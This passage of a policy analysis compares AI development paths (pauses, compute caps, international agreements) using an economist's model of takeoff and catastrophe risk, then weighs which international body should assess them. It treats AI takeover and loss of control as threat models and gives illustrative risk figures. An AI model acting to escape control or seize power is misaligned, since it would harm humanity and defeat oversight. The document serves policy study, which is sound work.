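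Those who want numbers reply that every decision about AI already implies an estimate of the risk. A government that allows a training run is acting as if the benefit were worth the risk, and writing the estimate down lets others challenge it. Numerical probabilities can also be multiplied along a chain of events, and they make rules more precise. For example, the AI Futures Project has suggested a limit of a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. That sounds strict, but if one company ran at the limit for a year, the chance would add up to about 11 percent, which nobody could work out if the limit were just "low".

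Wisakanto and colleagues take a middle position by estimating in bands, usually a factor of ten or more wide, because exact figures for unprecedented events imply knowledge that nobody has. Bands are easier to agree on, and a written reason for each lets others review the estimate. But bands lose information, since a policy that reduces a risk by a third may not move it into another band. A band can also mislead when it combines the views of two camps. In the 2023 project, estimates ranged from 0.12 to 20 percent, but hardly anyone held a view near the middle, so the range is not evidence that the truth probably lies there. The panel should publish such estimates as two clusters, with the assumptions behind each.

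Ordered ratings such as "low" and "high" are the least specific way to express risk. They are useful when evaluators can tell that a risk has grown but not by how much, as with Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low". But like Barnett and Scher's ratings, they have no fixed probabilities, so nobody can weigh a "low" risk of extinction against 1.5 million lives lost to delay. They also hide disagreement, because people with very different probabilities in mind can agree on the same word.

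How precisely a government needs to estimate a risk depends on the decision it faces. One skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project thought policy should be the same for a 1 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity dies as for a 25 percent chance, since both are far too high. In Growiec and Prettner's example, a planner with θ = 1 would accept both the 0.12 percent risk forecast by the skeptics and the 20 percent risk forecast by the concerned group, so settling their dispute would not change the planner's decision. At θ = 1.5, the planner would accept the lower risk and refuse the higher one, so the decision would depend on which forecast is right. The comparison is rough because the forecasts cover the whole century and the model concerns a single moment.

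Ratios between paths are often easier to defend than the risk on any one path. In the fault tree, halving the chance that someone builds a self-improving AI halved the total, however wrong the other numbers were. The panel could therefore report with some confidence that a cap would roughly halve a risk, but with much less confidence how large that risk was. A minister would still need both figures, because a cap that halves the risk and delays medicine by three years would remove ten percentage points from a 20 percent risk but only 0.06 points from a 0.12 percent risk.

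## A worked comparison of paths

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, models how long two rival powers could keep up a joint pause in AI development. The model is small enough to try the framework on. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and took several of them from the AI Futures Project. The risks below show how paths compare under stated assumptions and are not estimates of the real danger.

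### The model and its inputs

The model covers a "takeoff", the period from the first AI that can do all the work of machine learning engineers to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Developers divide their compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Capability advances at

speed = φ(F) × (research compute)^ε

F is the capability reached so far, from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. φ(F) is the productivity of research at that level, and it rises tenfold during the takeoff because better AI does better research. Research capacity is the second factor, (research compute)^ε. The exponent ε is 0.5, so four times the compute only doubles research speed. If compute doubles every six months, research capacity doubles every 12 months.

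This comparison measures danger as a hazard, the chance each month of a catastrophic failure or loss of control. At full speed, half of the hazard comes from using capable models and half from training stronger ones. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. The monthly hazards over the takeoff sum to H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance.

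| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% (25% in a lower case) | AI Futures Project (lower case from Gan) |
| Chance with required safety cases | About 40% | AI Futures Project |
| Rival's lag behind the leader | 6 months | AI Futures Project |
| Time for the rival to catch a halted leader | 12 months | AI Futures Project |
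| Doubling time of compute | 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Doubling time of research capacity | 12 months | Follows from ε = 0.5, also Gan's assumption |

A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. The AI Futures Project gave the 18 months and both percentages "for the sake of example". It said it was highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would go and how hard alignment is. The 75 percent figure is for an irreversible AI takeover, which people might survive. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that members of the group put the chance of literal extinction from misaligned AI at 10 to 30 percent.

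The 40 percent is the weakest of these inputs because it describes two different paths. In the AI Futures Project's example, outside assessors hold each of three companies to a risk of about 1 percent a month. The total risk then reaches 40 percent after about 17 months and would reach 60 percent after 30. Gan instead represents safety cases as a 12-month pause during which safety research continues and compute stops growing, so that the takeoff ends after 30 months. A year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by 0.36, which cuts the hazard from 1.39 to about 0.49. The pause itself adds about 0.02, and the total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40 percent risk. Gan set the strength of safety research to produce this result, so it is not independent evidence for the figure.

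### Why a pause has a clock

Suppose every developer stops capabilities research for 12 months at the start of the takeoff and then resumes at full speed. The takeoff ends less than 12 months late, because companies keep installing chips during the pause and research restarts with more compute.

The size of the loss follows from Gan's growth rate, though the calculation here is separate from the paper's. Set research capacity to 1 at the start and let it double every 12 months. The work done in an 18-month takeoff is the area under that curve:

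work = (12 / ln 2) × (2^(18/12) − 1) ≈ 31.7

Developers working at the starting rate would need 31.7 months to do as much. After a 12-month pause, capacity is 2, and the time T needed for the same work satisfies

(12 / ln 2) × 2 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 31.7

which gives T ≈ 11.2 months. The takeoff ends in month 23.2 instead of month 18, so the pause delays it by about 5 months, and growth in compute takes back the other 7. The productivity term φ drops out because it depends only on the capability already reached, so the amount of work left is the same whenever developers do it.

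Gan's tables are consistent with this. A secret program that starts a year into a pause and runs through the whole takeoff takes 11.24 months, and one that starts after two years takes 6.52. The same formula gives both figures, as well as Gan's finding that a leader who pauses for 36 months finishes in month 39.6.

If governments also stop the growth of compute during the pause, capacity is still 1 when research resumes. The takeoff then takes the usual 18 months, so the pause delays its end by the full 12 months. The table gives results for other paths, calculated the same way.

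| Path | Takeoff ends (month) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 | 0 |
| 6-month pause at the start | 20.4 | 2.4 |
| 12-month pause at the start | 23.2 | 5.2 |
| 24-month pause at the start | 30.5 | 12.5 |
| 36-month pause at the start | 39.6 | 21.6 |
| 12-month pause from month 15 | 28.6 | 10.6 |
| 12-month pause, compute frozen during it | 30 | 12 |
| No pause, compute frozen throughout | 31.7 | 13.7 |

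In the last row, freezing the stock of chips while research continues at full speed delays the end of the takeoff more than a year-long pause does. This supports Larsen's variant of Plan A, which limits the number of chips. But a freeze would have to cover every large buyer in the world, and the model does not include the harm to everyone who uses chips for something else.

Compute growth during a pause can take back at most 18 months, the length of the takeoff. It largely cancels a six-month pause but has little effect on a ten-year one. A late pause also loses less time than an early one. By month 15 the model is halfway through the capability scale, and only three months remain for the extra chips to speed up. The AI Futures Project also wants the extra time late in the takeoff because more capable AI can help with alignment. But it warns that a government planning to wait may never act,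 or may act after more dangerous milestones have passed.

### Adding a rival that keeps racing

So far every developer has followed the same rules. Gan adds a second country that starts six months behind, does its own research and also learns from the leader. Learning from the leader accounts for 81 percent of its early progress. There is less to learn as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, twice its original lag.

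The results depend on what happens when one country finishes its takeoff. In Gan's main case, the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to defend against the other's. In the alternative case, the second country continues its takeoff and adds its own risk until it finishes too.

| Path | Catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe if both countries finish |
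|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses 12 months, compute goes to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader pauses 12 months, compute goes to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader limits capabilities research to 5% of compute, with 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader limits capabilities research to 0.85%, with 25% for safety | 67% | 67% |
| Leader slows to keep monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
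| Leader does research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Both pause 24 months, with safety research | 7% | 79% |

A pause that includes safety research leaves a 29 percent risk, while a pause of the same scope and length in which companies only serve customers leaves a 71 percent risk. The AI Futures Project's simplest emergency measure is to make companies spend all their compute on customers. In Gan's model, a customer-only pause lets the rival overtake and loses most of the benefit.

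The ranking also depends on which column is used. If the first to finish ends the danger, a 12-month pause is the leader's best option without an agreement. If both finish, the best option is the 0.85 percent limit, which is mediocre in the first column. Under that limit, the rival catches up just as the leader finishes, around month 47, so the rival never continues alone. The limit even beats a 24-month pause by both countries, 67 percent to 79 percent. Gan says the rule in the first column is an assumption, not a result of the model.

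In the first column, risk ceilings and rules about older models do worse than racing. They slow the leader late in the takeoff, when each month is most dangerous, which lets a rival without such rules catch up at high capability. The AI Futures Project recommends both measures partly because they slow progress late. It also expects that the United States would speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, but Gan's paths do not allow for that. Which of the two is right depends on how quickly a government could reverse its rules.

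International agreement adds little to a short pause. The risk is 27 percent if both countries pause for 12 months and 29 percent if only the leader does. Agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. The leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead, but two countries that keep to an agreement can pause for 24 or 36 months, and a 36-month pause lowers the risk to 2.3 percent.

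### How long an agreement could last

Each month of compute growth during a joint pause shortens the time a cheater would need to catch up in secret. In the model, a rival would need 12 months if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though the visible gap in capability stays the same.

Gan calculates when a country gains by cheating on the agreement. In arbitrary units, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and a successful secret breakout 3.2. A cheater whom inspectors catch in time ends up in the race, with 1.0. Complying is therefore the better choice if the chance of getting caught is at least 32 percent. As the window for catching a cheater shrinks, each country has to spend more on monitoring to keep the chance that high. Neither will spend more than 1.5, its gain from cooperating instead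 of racing. The required spending reaches that limit in month 18.9, after which the countries no longer keep the agreement voluntarily.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Compute doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| Restarting takes 2 months | 10.9 |
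| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Rival has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

Plan A's pause lasts five years, so it would need much cheaper inspections or some other change. Stopping compute growth would be one such change, because the window shrinks only while compute grows. Gan says no evidence guides the values countries place on survival and control, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long any treaty would last.

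The 32 percent is enough to make cheating a bad bet on average, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that doubted its rival would calculate carefully might therefore want much more monitoring than the model requires.

### Published estimates for other paths

Most other estimates of delay come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects of Anthropic's recent commitments and of a longer industry-wide wait that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed.

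| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 (Larsen and Dean) | About a year | Intelligence explosion |
| 60- to 90-day wait before using a new model for AI research (Lifland) | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| The same wait (Lifland) | 3.5 to 5 months | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff (Lifland) | About 2 and 4 weeks | The same two milestones |
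| Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining (Lifland) | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |

The six-week delay gains so little because research continues while the big training run waits. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate. By the formula above, a complete six-week stop to capabilities research at the start of the takeoff would gain about 15 days. Anthropic has said the delay is for improving security and alignment, and its value for those purposes doesn't depend on the number of days gained.

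A short wait that applies to every new model adds up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate and supposes that the last stage of AI progress takes six generations of models, so the waits would total 12 weeks. But Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that researchers keep working during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days, and conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

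Companies' voluntary efforts would probably be modest too. Qubit recounts a show-of-hands poll that Daniel Kokotajlo took of about a hundred people, some 40 percent of whom worked at frontier AI companies. They typically expected the first company that automated its research to have a three-month lead and to give up a third of it, or one month, for safety.

Larsen and Dean call their own cap "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. Lifland goes further and argues that making the risk very small takes many years, which only an international deal could provide. Amodei, by contrast, thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and Lifland reads him as believing that the right domestic choices could make the risk very small.

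Plan A is the AI Futures Project's main proposal for a longer delay. Introducing a podcast episode on the plan, Rodriguez and Cox contrast its 2040 date for superintelligence with arrival in the next few years, which would make the delay roughly a decade. Gan's estimate of a 2.3 percent risk for a 36-month joint pause does not directly apply to Plan A, because the estimate assumes that both countries comply throughout and that safety research is as effective as in Gan's model.

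### Changing one input at a time

**The value of extra compute.** Whether a 12-month pause or a cap on research compute ranks higher depends on ε. The table compares the pause with a cut in the research share of compute from 64 to 15 percent, the example Larsen and Dean use, and keeps the full-speed takeoff at 18 months.

| ε | Delay from a 12-month pause (months) | Delay from the cap (months) |
|---|---|---|
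| 0.25 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 (Gan) | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 11.1 |

When ε is high, a cap slows progress more, but the chips installed during a pause also contribute more afterward. The ranking reverses at an ε of about one-third. Larsen's estimate of a sixfold slowdown corresponds to an ε of about 0.8, well above the value Gan chose. At 0.8 the formula gives a delay of 11 months, close to the year that Larsen and Dean expect. The match is weak evidence because Larsen contributed to both estimates.

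**The length of the takeoff.** If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, a 12-month pause at the start gains only 2 months, because there is more work left for the extra chips to speed up. If it lasts 9 months, the pause gains 8. The longer takeoff also leaves more risk after a pause. In Gan's 36-month version, the chance of catastrophe is 26 percent after a 24-month joint pause, up from 7 percent, and 49 percent after the leader's best pause without an agreement, up from 29 percent. Joint pauses still do better, and month 18.9 shifts only to month 19.1.

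In Gan's lower case, the starting risk of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent. Governments then have less to gain from cooperating, and at the standard cost of monitoring the agreement fails almost at once. But a higher starting risk can delay an agreement. When Gan puts the full scenario risk into the game, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would not resume racing even after catching a cheater, so nothing deters cheating. The agreement can begin only in month 6.1, after safety research has made a race more survivable, and it ends in month 10.4.

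For some people, unrestricted scaling ranks first if the starting risk is much lower. Gan's 12-month pause by the leader removes about 79 percent of the total hazard and delays the end of the takeoff by 5.2 months. For Growiec and Prettner's planner with a risk aversion of 1, that delay is as bad as a 0.57 percent chance of extinction, so the pause is worth it only if the starting risk is above roughly 0.7 percent. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put the risk at 0.12 percent, so with that planner's values they should reject the pause. With a risk aversion of 1.5 they should accept it, because the delay is then equivalent to less than a 0.01 percent chance of extinction. This comparison treats every catastrophe as extinction, which makes the pause look better than it should.

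**The rival's speed.** Scher and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up with a halted United States in around six months, half the time the AI Futures Project assumes. The United States could then pause for at most six months without losing its lead, and a pause of that length would gain 2.4. Acting alone loses most of its value, and the case for an agreement depends more on monitoring. Gan's model supports the same conclusion, because a rival that relies less on learning from the leader catches up sooner.

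### How much comes from one group

Five of the seven inputs in Gan's model came from the AI Futures Project, as did the model used for almost every delay in the table of published estimates. Gould and Bostock work outside the group but used its takeoff model, so their estimate of 126 days for a 60-day wait shows only that others can reproduce the group's results. As expected, the estimate falls within Lifland's range of 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

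A single input understates the group's uncertainty. Gan reports that the group's published forecasts for the length of the takeoff have medians of 9 to 18 months, but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. Gan's slow case of 36 months is shorter than all of those 90th percentiles.

Few outside views are about paths. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects potential takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano broadly agrees with the AI Futures Project on how urgent the problem is, but his forecast does not address whether a cap would gain 5 months or 11, and the best-looking path depends on that difference.

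The panel would need at least two teams to estimate these numbers from separate evidence, which would be much easier for some inputs than for others. Researchers could estimate the rival's lag from the release dates and test scores of American and Chinese models. The catch-up time is harder to estimate because no leader has ever stopped. Gan had to infer how much of the rival's progress comes from learning from the leader, and the estimate rises from 58 to 94 percent as the assumed lead shrinks from 8 months to 4. Companies could measure ε by experiment. No such experiment exists for the chance of catastrophe, so the teams should at least ask different experts.

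Gan has made the inputs easy to exchange. The paper's replication package records the source of each parameter, and a web page runs the model in a browser.

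## Who would carry out the assessment

Gan is a single economist who compared the paths using inputs taken mostly from other people's work. A government deciding whether to cap its own companies would want a source that other governments also accept. That source needs to be scientifically sound, independent of anyone with a stake in the answer, and fast, and it needs to give a say to the governments that have to act on its findings.

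These qualities conflict. Peer review improves the science, but much of the important work on AI never goes through it. Governments take findings more seriously when they help to write them, but they also slow the writing and may soften the result. Scientists working alone can be quick and blunt, but ministers can easily ignore them. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* that no single body could meet all these demands. Their paper followed a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, held with Oxford University.

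### What government approval costs

The IPCC gives governments an unusually large say. Its scientists write a long report from published research and then draft a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from 195 countries must approve every line of the summary before the IPCC publishes it. Governments find it hard to dismiss sentences they have approved, which helps the findings enter national and international policy. Pouget and colleagues say the whole process takes five to seven years. They also note the accusation that the IPCC has been too optimistic about the effects of warming for the sake of political compromise.

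An AI assessment published on that schedule in late 2026 would have begun before ChatGPT existed. Even at the slower of the rates METR has measured, the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, which would mean about 380-fold growth in five years. The trend can't be relied on to hold that long, but the summary would still describe systems that people had stopped using.

Delegates would also find it harder to approve text on AI research paths than on the emissions scenarios used in climate physics, because each AI path includes a policy. If they argued over how much time a chip limit would gain, they would be arguing over a treaty their governments might be negotiating. Pouget and colleagues expect governments to politicize scenarios and forecasts more easily if they help draft them.

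Governments are less involved in two other international bodies. In IPBES, which assesses biodiversity, member states help set the scope of each report and approve the summary, usually in less detail than at the IPCC. IPBES authors can also use government reports and other work that has not been peer reviewed. In UNSCEAR, the UN committee on radiation, governments supply data and comment on drafts but approve nothing. Pouget and colleagues think the UNSCEAR model suits AI badly because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee has only 31 member countries, and it avoids economic questions.

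A panel on research paths could borrow from both. Governments would help choose the paths, and only scientists would approve the results. A government could still reject the results, but it could not complain that the panel had ignored the policy it wanted tested.

### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government commissioned the older of the two existing assessments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio chairs it and has final responsibility for the text. More than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes existing research. An advisory panel comments on drafts but cannot block them. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated the panel's members, and the listed nominators include China but not the United States. Outside reviewers included Anthropic,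 Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The second edition covers less than the first. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capability and leaves bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to other assessments, including the UN's. It mentions AI's benefits but does not assess them in as much depth as the risks, so someone comparing research paths would need another source for the value of faster progress.

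Bengio and colleagues use the OECD's four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, which range from a plateau to rapid acceleration. For each scenario, they describe what AI could do, how the world might get there and a historical precedent. For example, the speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then leveled off, while DNA sequencing sped up for two decades as new methods arrived. The causes they give for slower or faster progress are technical and economic, such as falling returns from larger training runs, energy shortages, lost investment or new algorithms. None of the scenarios has progress slowing because governments decide to limit it.

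The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20 percent and superforecasters 8 percent. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent on the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. That assumption concerns capability, but to help compare research paths, forecasters could answer the same question on the assumption that governments had capped research compute.

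Another of the forecasts shows how quickly such material goes out of date. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that experts gave AI an even chance of solving 75 percent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2030. By July, the UN's scientific panel on AI put the best score on the test at 88 percent. The two figures may cover somewhat different sets of problems, but the forecast had probably come true within months of its publication.

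The Safety Report team has tried to keep up by publishing short updates between editions, one in October 2025 and another, on risk management, that November (International AI Safety Report, 2025). Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes the team's view that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report".

### The UN's scientific panel

The second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, has a much wider membership and a firmer legal basis. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created it with 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The current co-chairs are Bengio, from Canada, and the journalist Maria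 Ressa, from the Philippines.

The panel publishes one summary report a year and can add briefs on single topics. The summary report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and governments cannot approve or change the text. The co-chairs report to the General Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution provides for staff only "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions, including from companies. The UN must make these contributions public.

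The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote in August 2025. When the secretary-general proposed the 40 members in February 2026, however, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2; only Paraguay joined it in voting against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). According to AP (2026), the American delegate called the panel an overreach and the selection opaque, though two Americans are members. The secretary-general said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

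In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a further resolution, which Russia had drafted to support the panel and the UN's annual dialogue on AI governance (РАПСИ, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*, 2026). The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026), and the United States and the EU objected. Some of the 57 may have objected to the sponsor or the wording rather than the panel, which EU members had supported in February. Still, any proposal to give the panel more work would now face a divided Assembly.

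The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July, less than five months after its members took office. The report includes a short list of expected developments. In the short term, the panel expects larger models and early AI agents that handle real tasks. In the medium term, it expects networks of agents, AI combined with robots, and "established governance frameworks". In the long term, it expects self-improving AI and exponentially faster progress. The list gives no dates or alternatives, and nothing on it depends on what governments do. It includes governance only as another expected development, so the report does not compare policy paths.

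In its preliminary report, the panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' voluntary commitments, and finds little evidence of how well they work in practice. It plans a brief on this question. Such evidence would help modelers estimate how much a written rule changes what companies do.

Its mandate excludes military AI, which would be a serious handicap. Without discussing military uses, the panel could hardly assess a US national project to build superintelligence, or great powers threatening to sabotage one another's data centers. It would also struggle to estimate the risk of war on any path.

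The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform the UN dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. At its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, the General Assembly may then decide whether to continue the panel, though the members' terms run until February 2029.

### Carnegie's case for two assessments

Pouget and colleagues had recommended a different division of labor while the UN was still negotiating. The UN would win governments' commitment by copying the IPCC as far as it could, with governments and scientists writing broad reports together over several years. A separate group of independent scientists would supply technical depth in a narrower report on advanced AI, published at least once a year. They warned that a purely scientific process inside the UN could weaken the treatment of risk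 and still fail to gain the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

They also compared possible hosts for the fast report, including the network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) and the International Science Council (ISC), which coordinates scientific organizations around the world.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness to disputes | Global inclusion |
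|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The UN then set up roughly what they had advised against, a panel of scientists that reports every year without government approval. The UK-led report continued past its initial one-year mandate and narrowed its scope, as they had hoped, but it has not moved to a permanent home, and the UK AI Security Institute still provides much of its secretariat. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) finds that the summits where the report began still depend on informal rules and an improvised secretariat.

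The world therefore has two annual reports by independent scientists and no slow report that governments have negotiated. Bengio leads both, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and advise the Safety Report. Pouget and colleagues wanted some overlap so that each report could draw on the other, but they warned the UN against relying too heavily on the Safety Report. Because the reports share people, a government that distrusted one would have some reason to distrust the other.

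### Data that companies keep to themselves

Whoever runs the assessment will need figures that only AI companies have. One is ε, which measures how much extra compute speeds up research. Gan's results depend on it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that, apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share. About 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, so the US government, which voted against the panel, is best placed to demand the data.

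One option is confidential access, in which outsiders examine a company's records and publish only their conclusions. METR's pilot with four rival companies suggests this can work. The assessors see far more than a public report would contain, but readers have to trust their conclusions without seeing the evidence, and a company that dislikes the conclusions may refuse them access next time.

Audited disclosure avoids the second difficulty if the law requires it. Larsen and Dean, for example, propose publishing audited compute totals. Anyone could then check a model against the figures or build a rival model. Disclosure suits totals better than experimental results, which companies would guard more closely.

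Pouget and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that collects data from companies, removes sensitive details and publishes combined figures. With so few companies, combined figures can still reveal individual ones. If the intermediary published the average research share of two companies as 55 percent, a company with a share of 60 percent could work out that its rival's was 50. With four companies, it would learn only the average of the other three. The intermediary could publish wide ranges instead, or delay publication by a year.

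For some inputs, modelers don't need to see the raw data. They could write the calculation for ε and have an intermediary run it inside each company and return only the estimate and its margin of error. Outsiders would still have to check that the company had supplied all its experiments, not just the convenient ones.

Members may also have conflicts of interest. Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, sits on the UN panel, and her employer would gain or lose from most of the research paths. Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the panel of people who know how frontier models work. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their terms, but it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. Publishing them would be an easy improvement.

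### Experts who disagree

In September 2026, at an event on the sidelines of the General Assembly, Barral and other panel members spoke out against apocalyptic talk about AI. Earlier that month, a former Anthropic employee had warned that the people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity before the decade ended. Gulf News' *Panel warns apocalyptic AI rhetoric obscures real but uncertain technology risks* reports that Barral, asked about such statements, said "investing in fear is not that helpful" and called for more investment in science. Ressa complained that people treat AI risk either as the end of humanity or as hardly important. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

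Comparing research paths is mostly extrapolation, so the panel cannot avoid this disagreement by staying with what is known. In its preliminary report, the panel relied on broad wording. The members affirm a "broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point. They warn that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes, but they don't say how likely that is. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both accept that warning, so it is little help in choosing between a cap and no cap.

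Minority statements would make the disagreement visible. The Safety Report's 2024 interim edition carried one, in which Ireland's representative called its general tone "excessively negative", but readers could not tell which finding Ireland rejected. A more useful statement would name an assumption and show what changes without it. For example, three members might think that ε is 0.25 instead of 0.5, in which case Gan's year-long pause gains 7.6 months instead of 5.2. Asking for this much detail would also discourage dissent for show.

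Experts who agreed on a path could still disagree about its effects. The UN panel cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and other forecasters, whose median estimate was that AI would contribute about 1.2 percent a year to US productivity growth by 2030, or 1.9 to 2 percent if AI progressed rapidly. Most of the disagreement was among people considering the same scenario, who differed over how labor markets would absorb AI. The panel would therefore have to publish the spread of opinion within each path as well as the differences between paths.

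Frequent short updates also help, because members who will never agree on the chance of extinction can still agree that AI systems have scored higher on a test than forecast. The panel could decide in advance which measurements would trigger an update, such as compute growing faster than a path allows, and then revise only the results that depend on them. The annual report would cover disagreements that take longer to settle. Both bodies could already do this, since the Safety Report team publishes updates and the UN panel can issue briefs at any time. The main danger is that frequent updates could lead the scientists to focus on whatever is in the news.

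### An existing body or a separate modeling community

The quickest start would be to give the work to one of the two bodies. The Safety Report's team could add policies to its four existing scenarios, and the UN panel says it is ready to take on new tasks that member states set. Both have an audience among governments, and neither would need a new treaty.

However, both bodies summarize existing research instead of doing their own modeling, and there is little research yet on how the same AI system would develop under different rules. If the UN panel wrote the paths and ran the models, it would be assessing its own work. The IPCC avoided this problem by leaving scenario-building to researchers. The panel's 40 members come from fields as varied as journalism, linguistics and robotics. This range helps them judge evidence on many subjects but is less useful for building a model of AI research.

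In a separate modeling community, several teams would run the same paths with the same inputs and publish the results for the two bodies to assess. The community would need a coordinator, a shared archive and a rule for admitting new teams. Models of AI progress are far smaller than climate models, so most of the money would go to staff, and a first round might take months instead of years.

Its main weakness would be a narrow range of views, since so many current estimates trace back to the AI Futures Project. A coordinator would have to recruit teams that expect slow progress or favor rapid development, and pay them to take part. The OECD has the most relevant experience, having written the scenarios the Safety Report uses, but China is not a member. The International Science Council is more inclusive but often relies on funding for single projects, so its independence would partly depend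 on who funded the assessment.

The separate community seems the better choice. The Safety Report could assess its results first, and the UN panel could then present them to all governments. A round that began in early 2027 would probably miss the May dialogue but could be ready when the General Assembly considers the panel's future. Researchers could also start without a UN vote, and American teams and companies could take part even while their government rejects the panel.

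## How the results could inform policy

Once a panel has compared the research paths, ministers will ask it which one to take. The IPCC does not answer such questions. It aims for information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" (IPCC, 2010), and the principles it approved in Vienna require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy" (IPCC, 1998). It can write that net-zero emissions by mid-century would limit warming, but not that governments should aim for them.

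### Where advice becomes instruction

Governments have never agreed on where that line runs. In *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, Mahony describes the dispute over the "burning embers", a diagram of colored bars showing the temperatures at which its authors expected different climate impacts. They meant to let governments decide how much warming was dangerous. An American reviewer found a later version of the diagram's chapter far too prescriptive, while a German reviewer wanted it to discuss 2°C as a limit more. When governments met to approve the next report, Britain proposed removing the diagram's dotted lines to make it look neutral, and Slovenia supported the proposal.

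An AI panel would have to separate describing policies from recommending them in every table, because the research paths it compares are themselves policies. In Gan's illustrative model, for example, a 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research, cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than half, to 29 percent. This result only describes what a pause would do under stated assumptions, though anyone who fears catastrophe will read it as a recommendation. A reader who thinks the starting risk is far lower can accept the reasoning and still reject the pause. For single findings like this one, the panel can keep description separate from recommendation.

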